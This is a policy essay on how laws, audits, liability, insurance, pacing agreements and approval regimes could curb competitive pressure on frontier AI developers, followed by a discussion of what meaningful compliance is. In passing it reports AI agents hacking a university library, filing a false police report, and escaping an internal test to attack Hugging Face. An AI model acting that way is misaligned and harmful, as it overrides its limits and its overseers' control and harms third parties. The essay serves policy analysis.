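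Florida's allegation about motive is almost the same as California's. The state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting "speed to market and commercial gain" ahead of users' safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's request for an injunction. The request concerns a product already on sale, so an order could directly reduce OpenAI's revenue. Florida also names Altman personally. A chief executive who might have to pay damages himself has a reason to delay even a profitable launch, unless the company covers his losses.

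The nonprofits' case comes closest to the industry-wide explanation. They cite incidents involving different developers' agents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If a court ordered all five companies to adopt the same safeguards, and the order was enforced equally, none could gain on the others by complying less. However, suing is harder for the nonprofits than for the state, because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

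## Which measures would reduce the competitive pressure itself?

Legislators, researchers and some developers have proposed measures that would act before a violation, unlike the lawsuits against OpenAI. Each would change some part of the formula for the incentive to violate: what a developer gains by moving first (G), its chance of being caught (p), the penalty (F), or its other losses, including harm it has to pay for (L). Competitive pressure enters the formula through G, and only some of the proposals reduce G. The rest raise the expected penalty or the other losses from a violation.

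### Minimum standards that developers do not write

Suppose careful testing of a new model takes four weeks. One company, Alder, promises four weeks of testing in its framework, and another, Birch, promises one. Birch can launch each model three weeks earlier than Alder without breaking any law, which gives Alder a strong reason to weaken its promise. If the state required four weeks from both, Birch would lose its lawful head start, and Alder could not lawfully shorten its testing by rewriting its framework.

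The temptation would remain, because Birch could still get its head start by breaking the law. Recorded violations might rise after a state introduced a good standard, since some shortcuts that used to be lawful would now be violations. A standard therefore needs inspections and serious penalties to enforce it.

California may adopt this approach. In November 2026, Governor Newsom announced recommendations that would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for AI developers (*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, Random Lengths News, 2026). Independent testers would check developers during training, development and deployment.

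Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private regulators write the detailed rules instead of officials. The government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the target.

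Private regulators might also compete by being lenient, as emissions testing stations do. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government oversee the regulators and have the power to withdraw their licenses. That works well if officials can measure the outcome. But catastrophes are so rare that a lenient regulator could go a decade without one, so officials would have to judge it by something else, such as how many dangerous models its tests detected.

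An American company hires and pays its own auditor, as an AI developer will in Illinois. But a separate body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, so a company can't decide for itself what counts as a debt. In 2002 Congress created another body to inspect the auditors of listed companies, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden large debts in separate partnerships. Accounting rules had let companies leave some such partnerships off their books if outsiders supplied as little as 3% of the capital. Having an outside standard did not stop Enron, but it gave investigators something to measure the accounts against.

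Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that governments can write such standards for AI in time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that several laws covered models based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers then found that extra training after the main run could greatly improve a model, and many of these thresholds would have missed the resulting models even though they were clearly at the frontier. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say which version a rule covers.

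These are good objections to fixed thresholds and long lists of prescribed tests, but they are weaker against a standard for the company. Ball himself prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models. For example, a state could require every large developer to let outsiders attack its safeguards for a minimum number of days before each major release. That rule would not go out of date when training methods changed, though developers would argue about what counted as a major release.

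Waiting to regulate also has risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack came to light without the law's incident reports.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) explained that the bill SB 813 would create a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding one for developers that wanted to go further. The commission would include two industry representatives, an AI safety academic and the attorney general, and would review its standards every year. The version that became law in September has no commission and no minimum standard for models.

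OpenAI supports a different kind of common rule. It has endorsed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A shared law would save developers from following fifty different ones, but Alder could still comply with four weeks of testing and Birch with one.

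### Audits, and who hires the auditor

An audit mainly raises p, the chance that someone discovers a violation. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one, starting in January 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and recommend improvements, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the report. Skipping the audit is also a violation.

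An audit should make a skipped test much easier to discover, but the risk of discovery alone may not deter developers from skipping it. In the earlier example, a three-week head start brought a developer $23 million in extra revenue, of which $2.3 million might be profit. If an audit raised the chance of detection from 10% to 90%, the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $900,000 at most. The developer would still gain, unless it also lost customers because of the published finding.

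California has passed two audit laws, and neither requires a developer to have an audit. The first, SB 813, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides how to judge applicants, who must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An approved auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

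AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the company for a year afterward, but legislators removed that ban. An auditor can therefore lawfully finish auditing a company in December and apply for a job there in January.

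Newsom has since told the agency to move faster. His September executive order requires it to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and finish key work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The software trade association BSA opposed SB 813 because it considers the market for AI audits too young for a state scheme and thinks the bill has too few safeguards to ensure that auditors are competent. But the market's immaturity is also a reason to start now, because a state that suddenly needed audits might otherwise have to accept whatever auditors were available. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 in 2025 as a way to have reliable auditors ready if a later law requires audits.

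Auditors' independence is harder to secure than their competence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The pressure would be especially strong in such a small market. If three auditors divided six large developers equally, each would lose half its business by losing one client.

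The November recommendations propose that California consider having state officials assign the auditors. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly when they were randomly assigned, paid centrally and checked for accuracy. The experiment made all three changes together, so assignment alone would not fully copy it. The recommendations would also let the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lost their independence or expertise.

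Even an honest auditor can establish little about safety if the developer's commitments are undemanding. Suppose Alder promises to test for biological risk "where appropriate" and its staff decide that no test is appropriate for its newest model. An auditor can confirm that they made and recorded that decision. Her report will be accurate and favorable, although nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Better audits could also weaken frameworks, because a developer that expects to be caught breaking its promises has more reason to avoid ambitious ones.

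An evaluator who judges the danger itself would avoid part of this problem. Anthropic's 2026 policy proposal, quoted by the Assembly committee, would give an outside evaluator the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. SB 813 would also allow this, since auditors propose their own tests and measures when they apply for approval. But the bill's scheme is voluntary, so a developer could choose the auditor whose tests suited it best or not use an auditor at all.

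### Making developers pay for the harm

When the biological weapons test was all that kept Alder from a larger market share, skipping it left the company 20 better off, even after 10 in losses from accidents. The example also included 200 of harm to the public, which Alder did not pay for. If courts made Alder pay for just over a tenth of that harm, skipping the test would stop being profitable. Liability raises L even if no inspector notices the skipped test, although a victim would have to show that the model caused the harm.

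Ball would use the threat of liability to persuade developers to accept oversight. In his plan, the government authorizes several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certification is voluntary. Certified developers are protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, while the rest keep their ordinary legal risk.

This bargain works only if the protection is worth more than the oversight costs. If Alder would lose 20 by doing the extra safety work while Birch stayed out, it would have to expect to save more than 20 in lawsuits before joining. The protection is worth a lot only if courts often blame developers for what their users do, but in that case ordinary liability was already giving Alder a good reason to be careful, and certification would weaken that reason. Ball includes safeguards against private bodies competing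 to be lenient, and the bargain depends on whether those safeguards work.

SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. One early version would have given the developer of a certified model a defense against claims for injury or property damage. A later version only had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators then removed the protection. Under the enacted law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence. When Ball wrote his paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill. He has since joined OpenAI.

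Liability also fails to deter a company that can't pay for the damage. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and skipping its safety work raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.5%. The extra risk costs the public $400 million a year on average. But the developer can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so the extra risk costs it only $40 million a year. If the safety work costs $100 million a year, it will skip the work even though courts would hold it fully responsible. The largest developers are worth much more than this, but a bad enough disaster could bankrupt them too.

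Compulsory insurance might solve this problem. If the developer must insure the full $100 billion, an annual premium that matches the expected harm is $500 million without the safety work and $100 million with it. Spending $100 million on the work would then save $400 million a year in premiums. The developer also pays for the risk immediately, whether or not a disaster happens, so its managers can't easily ignore it while they race a rival.

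That result depends on the insurer noticing whether the developer does the work. If it charges everyone $300 million, the developer saves nothing by being careful, and it no longer risks even its own $10 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. An insurer can help prevent losses by inspecting the developer, charging more for risky conduct, leaving the developer to pay part of each loss, or refusing to insure it. Some insurers also pay for safety research.

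Trout finds that insurance has most to offer against rare disasters that harm people other than a company's customers, where markets do least. AI developers could cause such disasters, and he lists their race for market share among the reasons they are likely to take too little care. But he doesn't expect ordinary insurance to help much. He wants a law that specifically requires catastrophe cover and encourages the creation of a single specialized insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures.

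Joint ownership would give Alder a new interest in Birch's behavior, since a disaster at Birch would cost Alder money. Similarly, US federal law makes every nuclear reactor operator help pay for a very large accident at any reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up an institute through which they inspect and grade one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book, describes this system. But nuclear plants mostly sell power in separate regions and have little to gain from a rival's delay. AI developers, by contrast, would have to open their laboratories to inspectors who report to a company their rivals partly own.

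Critics of regulation by insurance, including the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, point out that insurers have often regulated their clients badly. Some charged too little to win business from other insurers, and some encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut. But it would still have almost no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and it would be owned by the companies it was supposed to discipline. Trout's employer insures AI and could benefit from a mandate, though he says it did not pay for the research.

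None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires developers to carry insurance. The vetoed SB 1047 would have clarified developers' legal liability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### An agreement to slow down

Developers could also agree to slow down together. This would reduce G directly, since a developer loses little by taking an extra month if its rivals take one too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), his plan has three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally.

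Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would host them too. Musk, whose company competes with both, posted "Dario is right". The pledges would let outsiders observe the work, but none of the three promised to delay a particular model. The terms of access also matter. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's terms kept them from judging how well its safeguards had worked. Hosting an evaluator under the same restrictions would satisfy the pledge, but the evaluator would learn little about why a test was skipped.

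Evaluators with real access could still make a slowdown possible, because each developer would know sooner if another broke the agreement. Suppose Alder and Birch repeat their contest with every new model. Each earns 50 per round if both are careful and 40 if both rush. If Alder cheats, it earns 70 once, after which Birch stops trusting it and both earn 40 in every later round. Let δ be the value Alder places on the next round compared with the present one. Alder keeps the agreement if

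$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 70 + \frac{40\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

The agreement therefore holds without any fine if both developers value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If Birch needs two rounds to notice the cheating, the figure rises to about 82%. But the race is most dangerous when a developer expects its next model to win the whole market. Such a developer has little reason to care about later rounds, so no amount of monitoring would make this agreement hold.

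American antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy, and a court may not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could get AI companies into legal trouble, and suggests passing it through the government or another third party.

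There are good reasons for antitrust law to restrict agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. AI developers could similarly meet to discuss safety and agree to do less of it. Congress could exempt agreements that an agency had approved and supervised, so that officials, not competitors, would decide whether a delay served the public.

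A slowdown does not need every developer in the world to join, though many people object that companies abroad would overtake those that slowed down. But it can't last long if an outsider is close behind. In the example, Alder and Birch each gain 10 per round by being careful together. If a foreign rival used the delay to take customers worth 6 from each, each would still be 4 better off than if they had both rushed. If the rival took more than 10 from each, the agreement would no longer be worth having.

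President Trump favors faster development because of competition from China, and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", CalMatters reports. California may instead limit the use of AI to design new AI systems by law. The November recommendations would let the government cap this use and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they spend on it. A legal cap doesn't depend on trust between rivals, so it avoids most of the antitrust problem. The cap would be hard to define, though, because engineers already use AI to write ordinary code, and a developer near the limit could reclassify some of its research as routine programming.

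### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer must show that a model is safe before selling it. Amodei called for one in June 2026. In his essay, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, he compares AI models to airplanes and says their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail high safety standards. An outside tester would examine every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Anthropic was more cautious in 2024, when it expected such testing to become law eventually but thought it was unclear what the standards should be.

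Approval changes the incentive because a developer that skips required work risks launching later. Suppose Alder can save three weeks by leaving out a test. If the reviewers notice, they send the application back, and Alder launches six weeks later than it would have by doing the work properly. Skipping the test then brings the launch forward on average only if the reviewers miss the omission more than two-thirds of the time. Unlike a fine capped at $1 million, the delay also becomes a larger penalty as the launch becomes more valuable.

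Developers would still race if they needed approval before launch. If every review takes two months, a developer that finishes three weeks before a rival still launches three weeks before it. Approval mainly stops developers from gaining that lead by neglecting the tests that reviewers check.

Amodei's own comparison shows how approval can fail. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX after its rival Airbus began selling a more efficient airplane. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's employees, certified the plane in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee later blamed both commercial pressure and excessive delegation. AI regulators would be under similar pressure to delegate, since most of the experts work for the developers. Still, the agency had the power to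 ground the 737 MAX, and did so for about 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars, which few fines could match.

A slow reviewer would also keep useful products from the public. A model that finds software flaws helps people repair them, so delaying its release can also be dangerous. A large company can withstand a delay more easily than a new one, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to favor an approval requirement. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

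A check at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Developers under pressure could also use a powerful model inside the company for months while waiting for approval to release it. These are strong reasons to also check models during training and internal use, as California's recommendations propose. Approval before training would be the earliest check, but officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, mostly from the developer's plans and the behavior of earlier models.

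### Pay and power inside the company

Managers decide whether to skip a test, and what they gain can differ from what the company gains. Suppose Alder's manager gets a $1 million bonus for launching before Birch, and there is a 40% chance that someone discovers the skipped test within five years. If Alder pays him immediately and can't recover the money, he loses nothing on discovery. If it holds the bonus for five years and cancels it on discovery, his expected bonus is still $600,000. If he would also lose $2 million in company shares, his expected loss from the bonus and shares together is $1.2 million, which is more than the bonus.

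Delaying bonuses may not be enough. From 2016, British regulators made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses and let banks recover money already paid. A simpler remedy is to stop tying managers' bonuses to launch dates. But many AI employees own shares in their company, so they benefit from a successful early launch even without a bonus, including the safety staff who are supposed to object to it.

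Companies can also give power to people with no financial stake. Anthropic has a trust whose members own none of its shares and can choose a majority of its board. In February 2026, the company nevertheless dropped its commitment to pause. This doesn't prove that the trust is weak, since the trustees may have accepted Karnofsky's argument that the commitment was badly designed, but it does show that independent directors won't necessarily keep a promise when competitors are moving ahead. Even trustees who care only about safety could conclude that the world is safer with their own company in the lead, and people at every company can reason the same way.

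Protecting employees who report violations would raise p at little cost. California's recommendations would extend the existing protection to contractors and former employees. This could matter a lot under SB 53, because a skipped test leaves few traces outside the company. Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally.

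A developer that is the only one to adopt these reforms may lose ground to one that pays its managers to rush. A law requiring the reforms of every large developer would remove the disadvantage of going first. American states have mostly left pay and board structure to the companies.

### A voluntary accord and a state plan

The federal government and California have taken different approaches. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

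An outside auditor could discover that a company had broken the accord, and the company might then lose customers because of the publicity, which would raise p and L a little. But the accord imposes no fine, and a signatory that rushes its next release gains as much as before. The American chemical industry's voluntary program had the same weakness for its first decade, when members faced no outside checks or expulsion. The accord's advantage over a state law is that it covers the main American competitors at once, and it did not need a vote in Congress.

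California's plan would have legal force if the legislature adopted it. Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The state could also order a developer to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterward.

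The "kill switch" has attracted most of the attention, but it would do little to reduce everyday competitive pressure. Because a skipped test is not an imminent catastrophe, a developer who skipped one would risk a shutdown only if something went badly wrong. State standards and assigned auditors would affect many more decisions, but they may be harder to pass. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but the statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention state standards. Legislators could propose bills from December 7, when they returned to Sacramento. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse every recommendation.

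| Measure | What it changes | Status in December 2026 | Where the pressure could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-written minimum standards | Reduces the head start a developer can lawfully gain (G) | Recommended in California | Risks and companies the standard leaves out |
| Independent audits | Raises the chance of detection (p) | Required in Illinois from 2028; voluntary in California | Weaker frameworks and more lenient auditors |
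| Liability and insurance | Makes the developer bear more of the harm (L) | Ordinary liability applies; none of the three state laws requires insurance | Developers with few assets or outside the courts' reach |
| Coordinated pacing | Reduces the gain from moving first (G) | Calls from developers and pledges to host evaluators | Foreign rivals and internal research |
| Approval before release | Reduces the gain from skipping tests (G) | Proposed by Amodei; not required by the three state laws | Training, internal use and countries without approval |
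| Pay and governance reforms | Reduces managers' personal gain; whistleblowers raise p | Mostly left to companies | Rivals that still reward speed |
| White House accord | May raise p and L slightly | Signed, but unenforceable | Anything a signatory would rather not do |

### Where the pressure would go instead

Most of these measures cover only large developers, which makes sense while only they can build the most dangerous models. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $10 million in two years, and companies far below the $500 million revenue line could afford it. They would face none of the main duties and could win customers from developers that faced them. A legislature could lower the line, but that would burden many small companies whose models were harmless. A threshold based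 on what a model can do would cover fewer of these companies, though someone would first have to test the model.

If reviewers examine only finished products, competitive pressure can instead lead developers to spend less time on security during training and testing, where a failure may be just as serious. A company-wide audit guards against this better than an approval system that covers only releases.

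A state can apply its rules to any developer that wants to sell there, wherever its offices are, so a developer can't easily escape them by moving abroad. Few companies would willingly give up the California market. The rules are much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because it may have no business in the state to lose. A shutdown order also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

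## Has a developer that meets the requirement complied in a meaningful sense?

Existing AI safety laws leave most of the competitive pressure in place, so a developer can fully obey them and still want to cut corners. Whether its compliance is meaningful depends on the test we apply. We could ask whether the developer did what the text requires, served the rule's purpose, made a disaster less likely, or would still comply if complying became expensive and nobody was watching.

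Three invented developers, all covered by California's SB 53, show how much the answers differ.

Cedar publishes a framework that addresses every required topic. It sets its threshold for biological risk so high that no foreseeable model could reach it, and says so openly. It runs the tests it promised and reports the results accurately, but the results never change what it does.

Elm discovers that its new model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. It holds the model back for four months, although its framework doesn't require it to and a rival is already selling something similar. The staff working on the problem also write the summary of internal risks that Elm must send to the state, and they submit it three weeks late.

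Maple promises thorough tests in its safety framework, runs them, and delays a launch when the results are bad. Its rivals have made similar promises, and the law requires all of the companies to keep them. Maple's chief executive has told her board that she would weaken the framework as soon as the rivals no longer had to follow theirs.

| Question | Cedar | Elm | Maple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it do what the text says? | Yes | No | Yes |
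| Did it serve the rule's purpose? | Transparency yes, safety no | Mostly, but officials learned of the danger late | Yes |
| Did risk fall? | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Would it comply if that were costly and unobserved? | Unknown, since its promises cost little | Probably, on the things that matter most | No |

### Doing what the text says

The case for judging developers by the text of the law alone starts from the premises that a company should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of it and that officials should treat companies in the same position alike.

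The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave an account of the first premise in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, for example by keeping his rules secret or changing them constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists the eight requirements that Fuller drew from this story. Rules must be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials must apply them as announced. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) quotes his view that nobody can have "a moral obligation to obey a legal rule that does not exist".

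SB 53 doesn't say how high a threshold may be, so fining Cedar for its high threshold would punish it for breaking an unwritten rule. Cedar could not have known where the attorney general would draw the line, and another developer with the same threshold might escape a fine because officials liked it better. This danger is greatest after an accident, when it is easy to decide that a company should have foreseen it. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey held that the state may make nobody suffer "except for a distinct breach of law", and Cedar has committed no such breach.

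Fuller went further in a passage quoted by the blogger DBx (2021). He thought a government must also respect the expectations it creates when it handles situations that no announced rule covers. If California let several frameworks like Cedar's pass without comment, it should at least warn Cedar before changing its position.

*Getting to the Rule of Law* explains that Friedrich Hayek valued clear and public rules because they make the state predictable, while Fuller also thought they respect human dignity. An AI company doesn't have human dignity, but it does need predictability because it has to decide months ahead how many testers to hire.

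But SB 53 lets developers write much of the rule themselves. Fuller wanted to protect people from a ruler who makes up the rules as he goes along. Cedar wrote its own threshold and can change it, so its position is very different from that of Rex's subjects. The legality argument is a strong reason not to fine Cedar, but it gives a customer or a legislator no reason to feel reassured by Cedar's compliance.

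According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fuller expected some tasks of government to need methods other than general rules, including what he called "managerial direction". Supervising a handful of very large AI developers may be one of those tasks. An official could then tell Cedar to lower its threshold before the next release, which would give Cedar fair notice without requiring the legislature to choose one threshold for every developer.

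### Serving the purpose

Fuller can also be cited for the opposite view. La Torre (1998), in *Fuller, Lon Louvois (1902–78)*, describes Fuller's insistence that anyone interpreting a law must consider what it is for. In a 1958 article, Fuller imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hasn't fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, yet the rule is obviously aimed at the other man.

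Elm resembles the passenger, and Cedar resembles the man with the pillow. The purposive reading assumes that legislators pass a law to achieve something and can't foresee every case, so a reader who ignores their aim will sometimes reach a result nobody wanted. This reading need not be unfair, since the man with the pillow can hardly claim he didn't know what the rule was for.

The purpose of SB 53 is much harder to identify. An earlier version would have required outside audits for some AI systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Some supporters wanted safer models, while others wanted a disclosure law that would not slow anyone down. If a court read a general duty of safety into the Act, it would give the first group something they failed to win in the legislature.

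Reading a rule according to its purpose doesn't always favor the stricter result, because developers can appeal to purpose too. OpenAI did so when it argued that a safeguard in its framework was meant only for autonomous models.

It doesn't completely excuse Elm either. The summary of internal risks exists so that officials know what a company is finding in its own laboratories. Elm's staff were still using the pathogen model in their research, and for three weeks the state knew nothing about it. Elm served one purpose of the law very well and another badly. A small fine for the late summary would be reasonable, but it would be absurd to treat Elm as a worse offender than Cedar overall.

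### Making a disaster less likely

On one view, a developer has complied with a safety rule in a meaningful sense only if the risk is lower than it would have been without the rule. Safety rules exist to reduce harm, and people who might die in a catastrophe have little reason to care how a developer interpreted a statute.

This works for a factory when a regulator can measure its pollution, but nobody can yet measure how much Maple's tests reduced the chance of a biological attack.

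A regulator would also have to decide what to compare the risk with. Suppose Maple's new safeguards halve the danger from any given model, but without them its latest model would be four times as dangerous as its previous one. The risk is then twice what it was last year and half what it would have been without the safeguards. Maple's neighbors can fairly complain that the risk has grown, even though Maple can fairly claim that its safeguards reduced it.

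Rivals complicate the test further. If half of Elm's customers switch to a rival product that is twice as dangerous per user while Elm holds back its model, the total risk is the same as if Elm had launched. It seems wrong to conclude that Elm's restraint didn't count, because Elm doesn't control what its rival sells.

The outcome test therefore works better for judging a law than for judging a company. Legislators should ask whether SB 53 makes catastrophes less likely. But a developer that ran honest tests and found no dangers has complied in a meaningful sense, even if the model was harmless and the tests reduced no risk.

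### Complying when nobody is looking

A driver who slows down only for speed cameras is still a danger on the rest of the road. Similarly, the incentive test for developers is whether they would still comply if compliance became burdensome and nobody was checking.

A developer's motive matters particularly in AI because it is evidence about the quality of tests that others can't check. Outsiders can see that a developer published a test result, but they usually can't see how hard the testers tried. If Maple cares only about keeping level with its rivals, we should expect it to do the visible work properly and save effort on the rest.

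The test is too strict as a definition of compliance, though. We normally say that someone who pays her taxes has complied with the law, even though she would cheat if the tax office closed. Maple has also done everything it could without losing customers to a less careful rival. No company can prevent that loss by having better intentions, because it would take a government that enforces the rule against everyone or an industry that keeps an agreement.

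Firms like Maple can do a lot of good, as the history of paper making shows. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) examines 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. The largest reductions in water pollution came from very expensive equipment. Mills argued about when to install it, but regulation eventually led them to do so despite the cost, partly because it implied that every competitor would have to make the same investment. The rivers became cleaner even though many mills would probably not have bought the equipment on their own.

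The incentive test also gives an odd result for Cedar, which could pass simply because its promises are so easy to keep. A regulator therefore has to judge how valuable the promises are before applying the test.

The incentive test is more useful as a warning to regulators. Maple has complied, but it will probably stop complying if enforcement weakens or a large rival escapes the law.

### Compliance with a law meant to produce evidence

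SB 53 makes more sense as the first of several laws. The Act's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins describe its measures as "evidence-generating transparency". Singer was a lead writer of the state's report, so he is well placed to explain the Act's aim, but less well placed to judge whether the Act achieves it.

By this standard, a developer complies in a meaningful sense if it honestly discloses what it does. It and its rivals can keep racing while the legislature learns what they test for, what they find and what they do about it.

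Even Cedar's useless framework has some value, because it shows that a developer can satisfy SB 53 with a threshold that no model will ever reach. That is a strong argument for minimum standards in the next law. A framework that described its threshold with vague words such as "appropriate" would look more respectable, but legislators would learn less from it. If every developer were as open as Cedar, the state could compare their thresholds and see whose was furthest from the rest.

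The aim is also harder to meet than it first appears, because a developer can comply with the text of the law without producing any useful evidence. For example, a state official said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell outside the Act's duty to report critical incidents. Singer and Phillips-Robins had pointed out in 2025 that the final reporting threshold was much higher than in earlier drafts, and that sharing less information might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. Ziosi and colleagues now want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

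Some evidence is missing because the law covers only developers whose models exceed a computing threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although American government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act includes a way to correct this, since California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating.

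Evidence also has to reach someone who can act on it. ARI objects that transparency may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers and that SB 53 has no plan for an emergency. If a company's report revealed an imminent catastrophe, officials would need legal powers to respond immediately, which SB 53 does not give them.

A rough calculation shows how much speed matters. Suppose a strict safety standard would cost 30 over ten years. It would prevent 100 of harm if developers' own frameworks are weak and nothing if they are good, and legislators think the two cases are equally likely. Passing the standard now is worth 20 on average (half of 100 is 50, minus the cost of 30). If honest disclosures first revealed whether the frameworks were weak, legislators would pass the standard only when needed, which is worth 35 on average (half of the 70 that remains after subtracting the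 cost from 100).

Waiting for the evidence is therefore worthwhile, but not for long. If the costs and harms are spread evenly over the ten years, each year of waiting loses a tenth of the 35. If the wait lasts longer than a little over four years, the legislature would have done better to act without evidence. The limit would be shorter if the danger were growing quickly, or if the disclosures were too vague to settle the question.

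### Can form become substance?

Defenders of paper requirements often argue that the requirements change a company gradually. Suppose Alder hires someone to write the risk summaries that SB 53 requires. She needs test results, so engineers have to make time for the tests. She starts attending launch meetings because she has to describe what was decided there. If she warns in writing that a test is unfinished, a manager who launches anyway knows that a court may later read the warning. After a few years, new employees assume that nobody launches without her report.

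Any of these steps could fail. Managers may stop inviting her, or lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by phone so there is no record. The habit can also outlast its usefulness if engineers keep running a familiar test that every new model passes.

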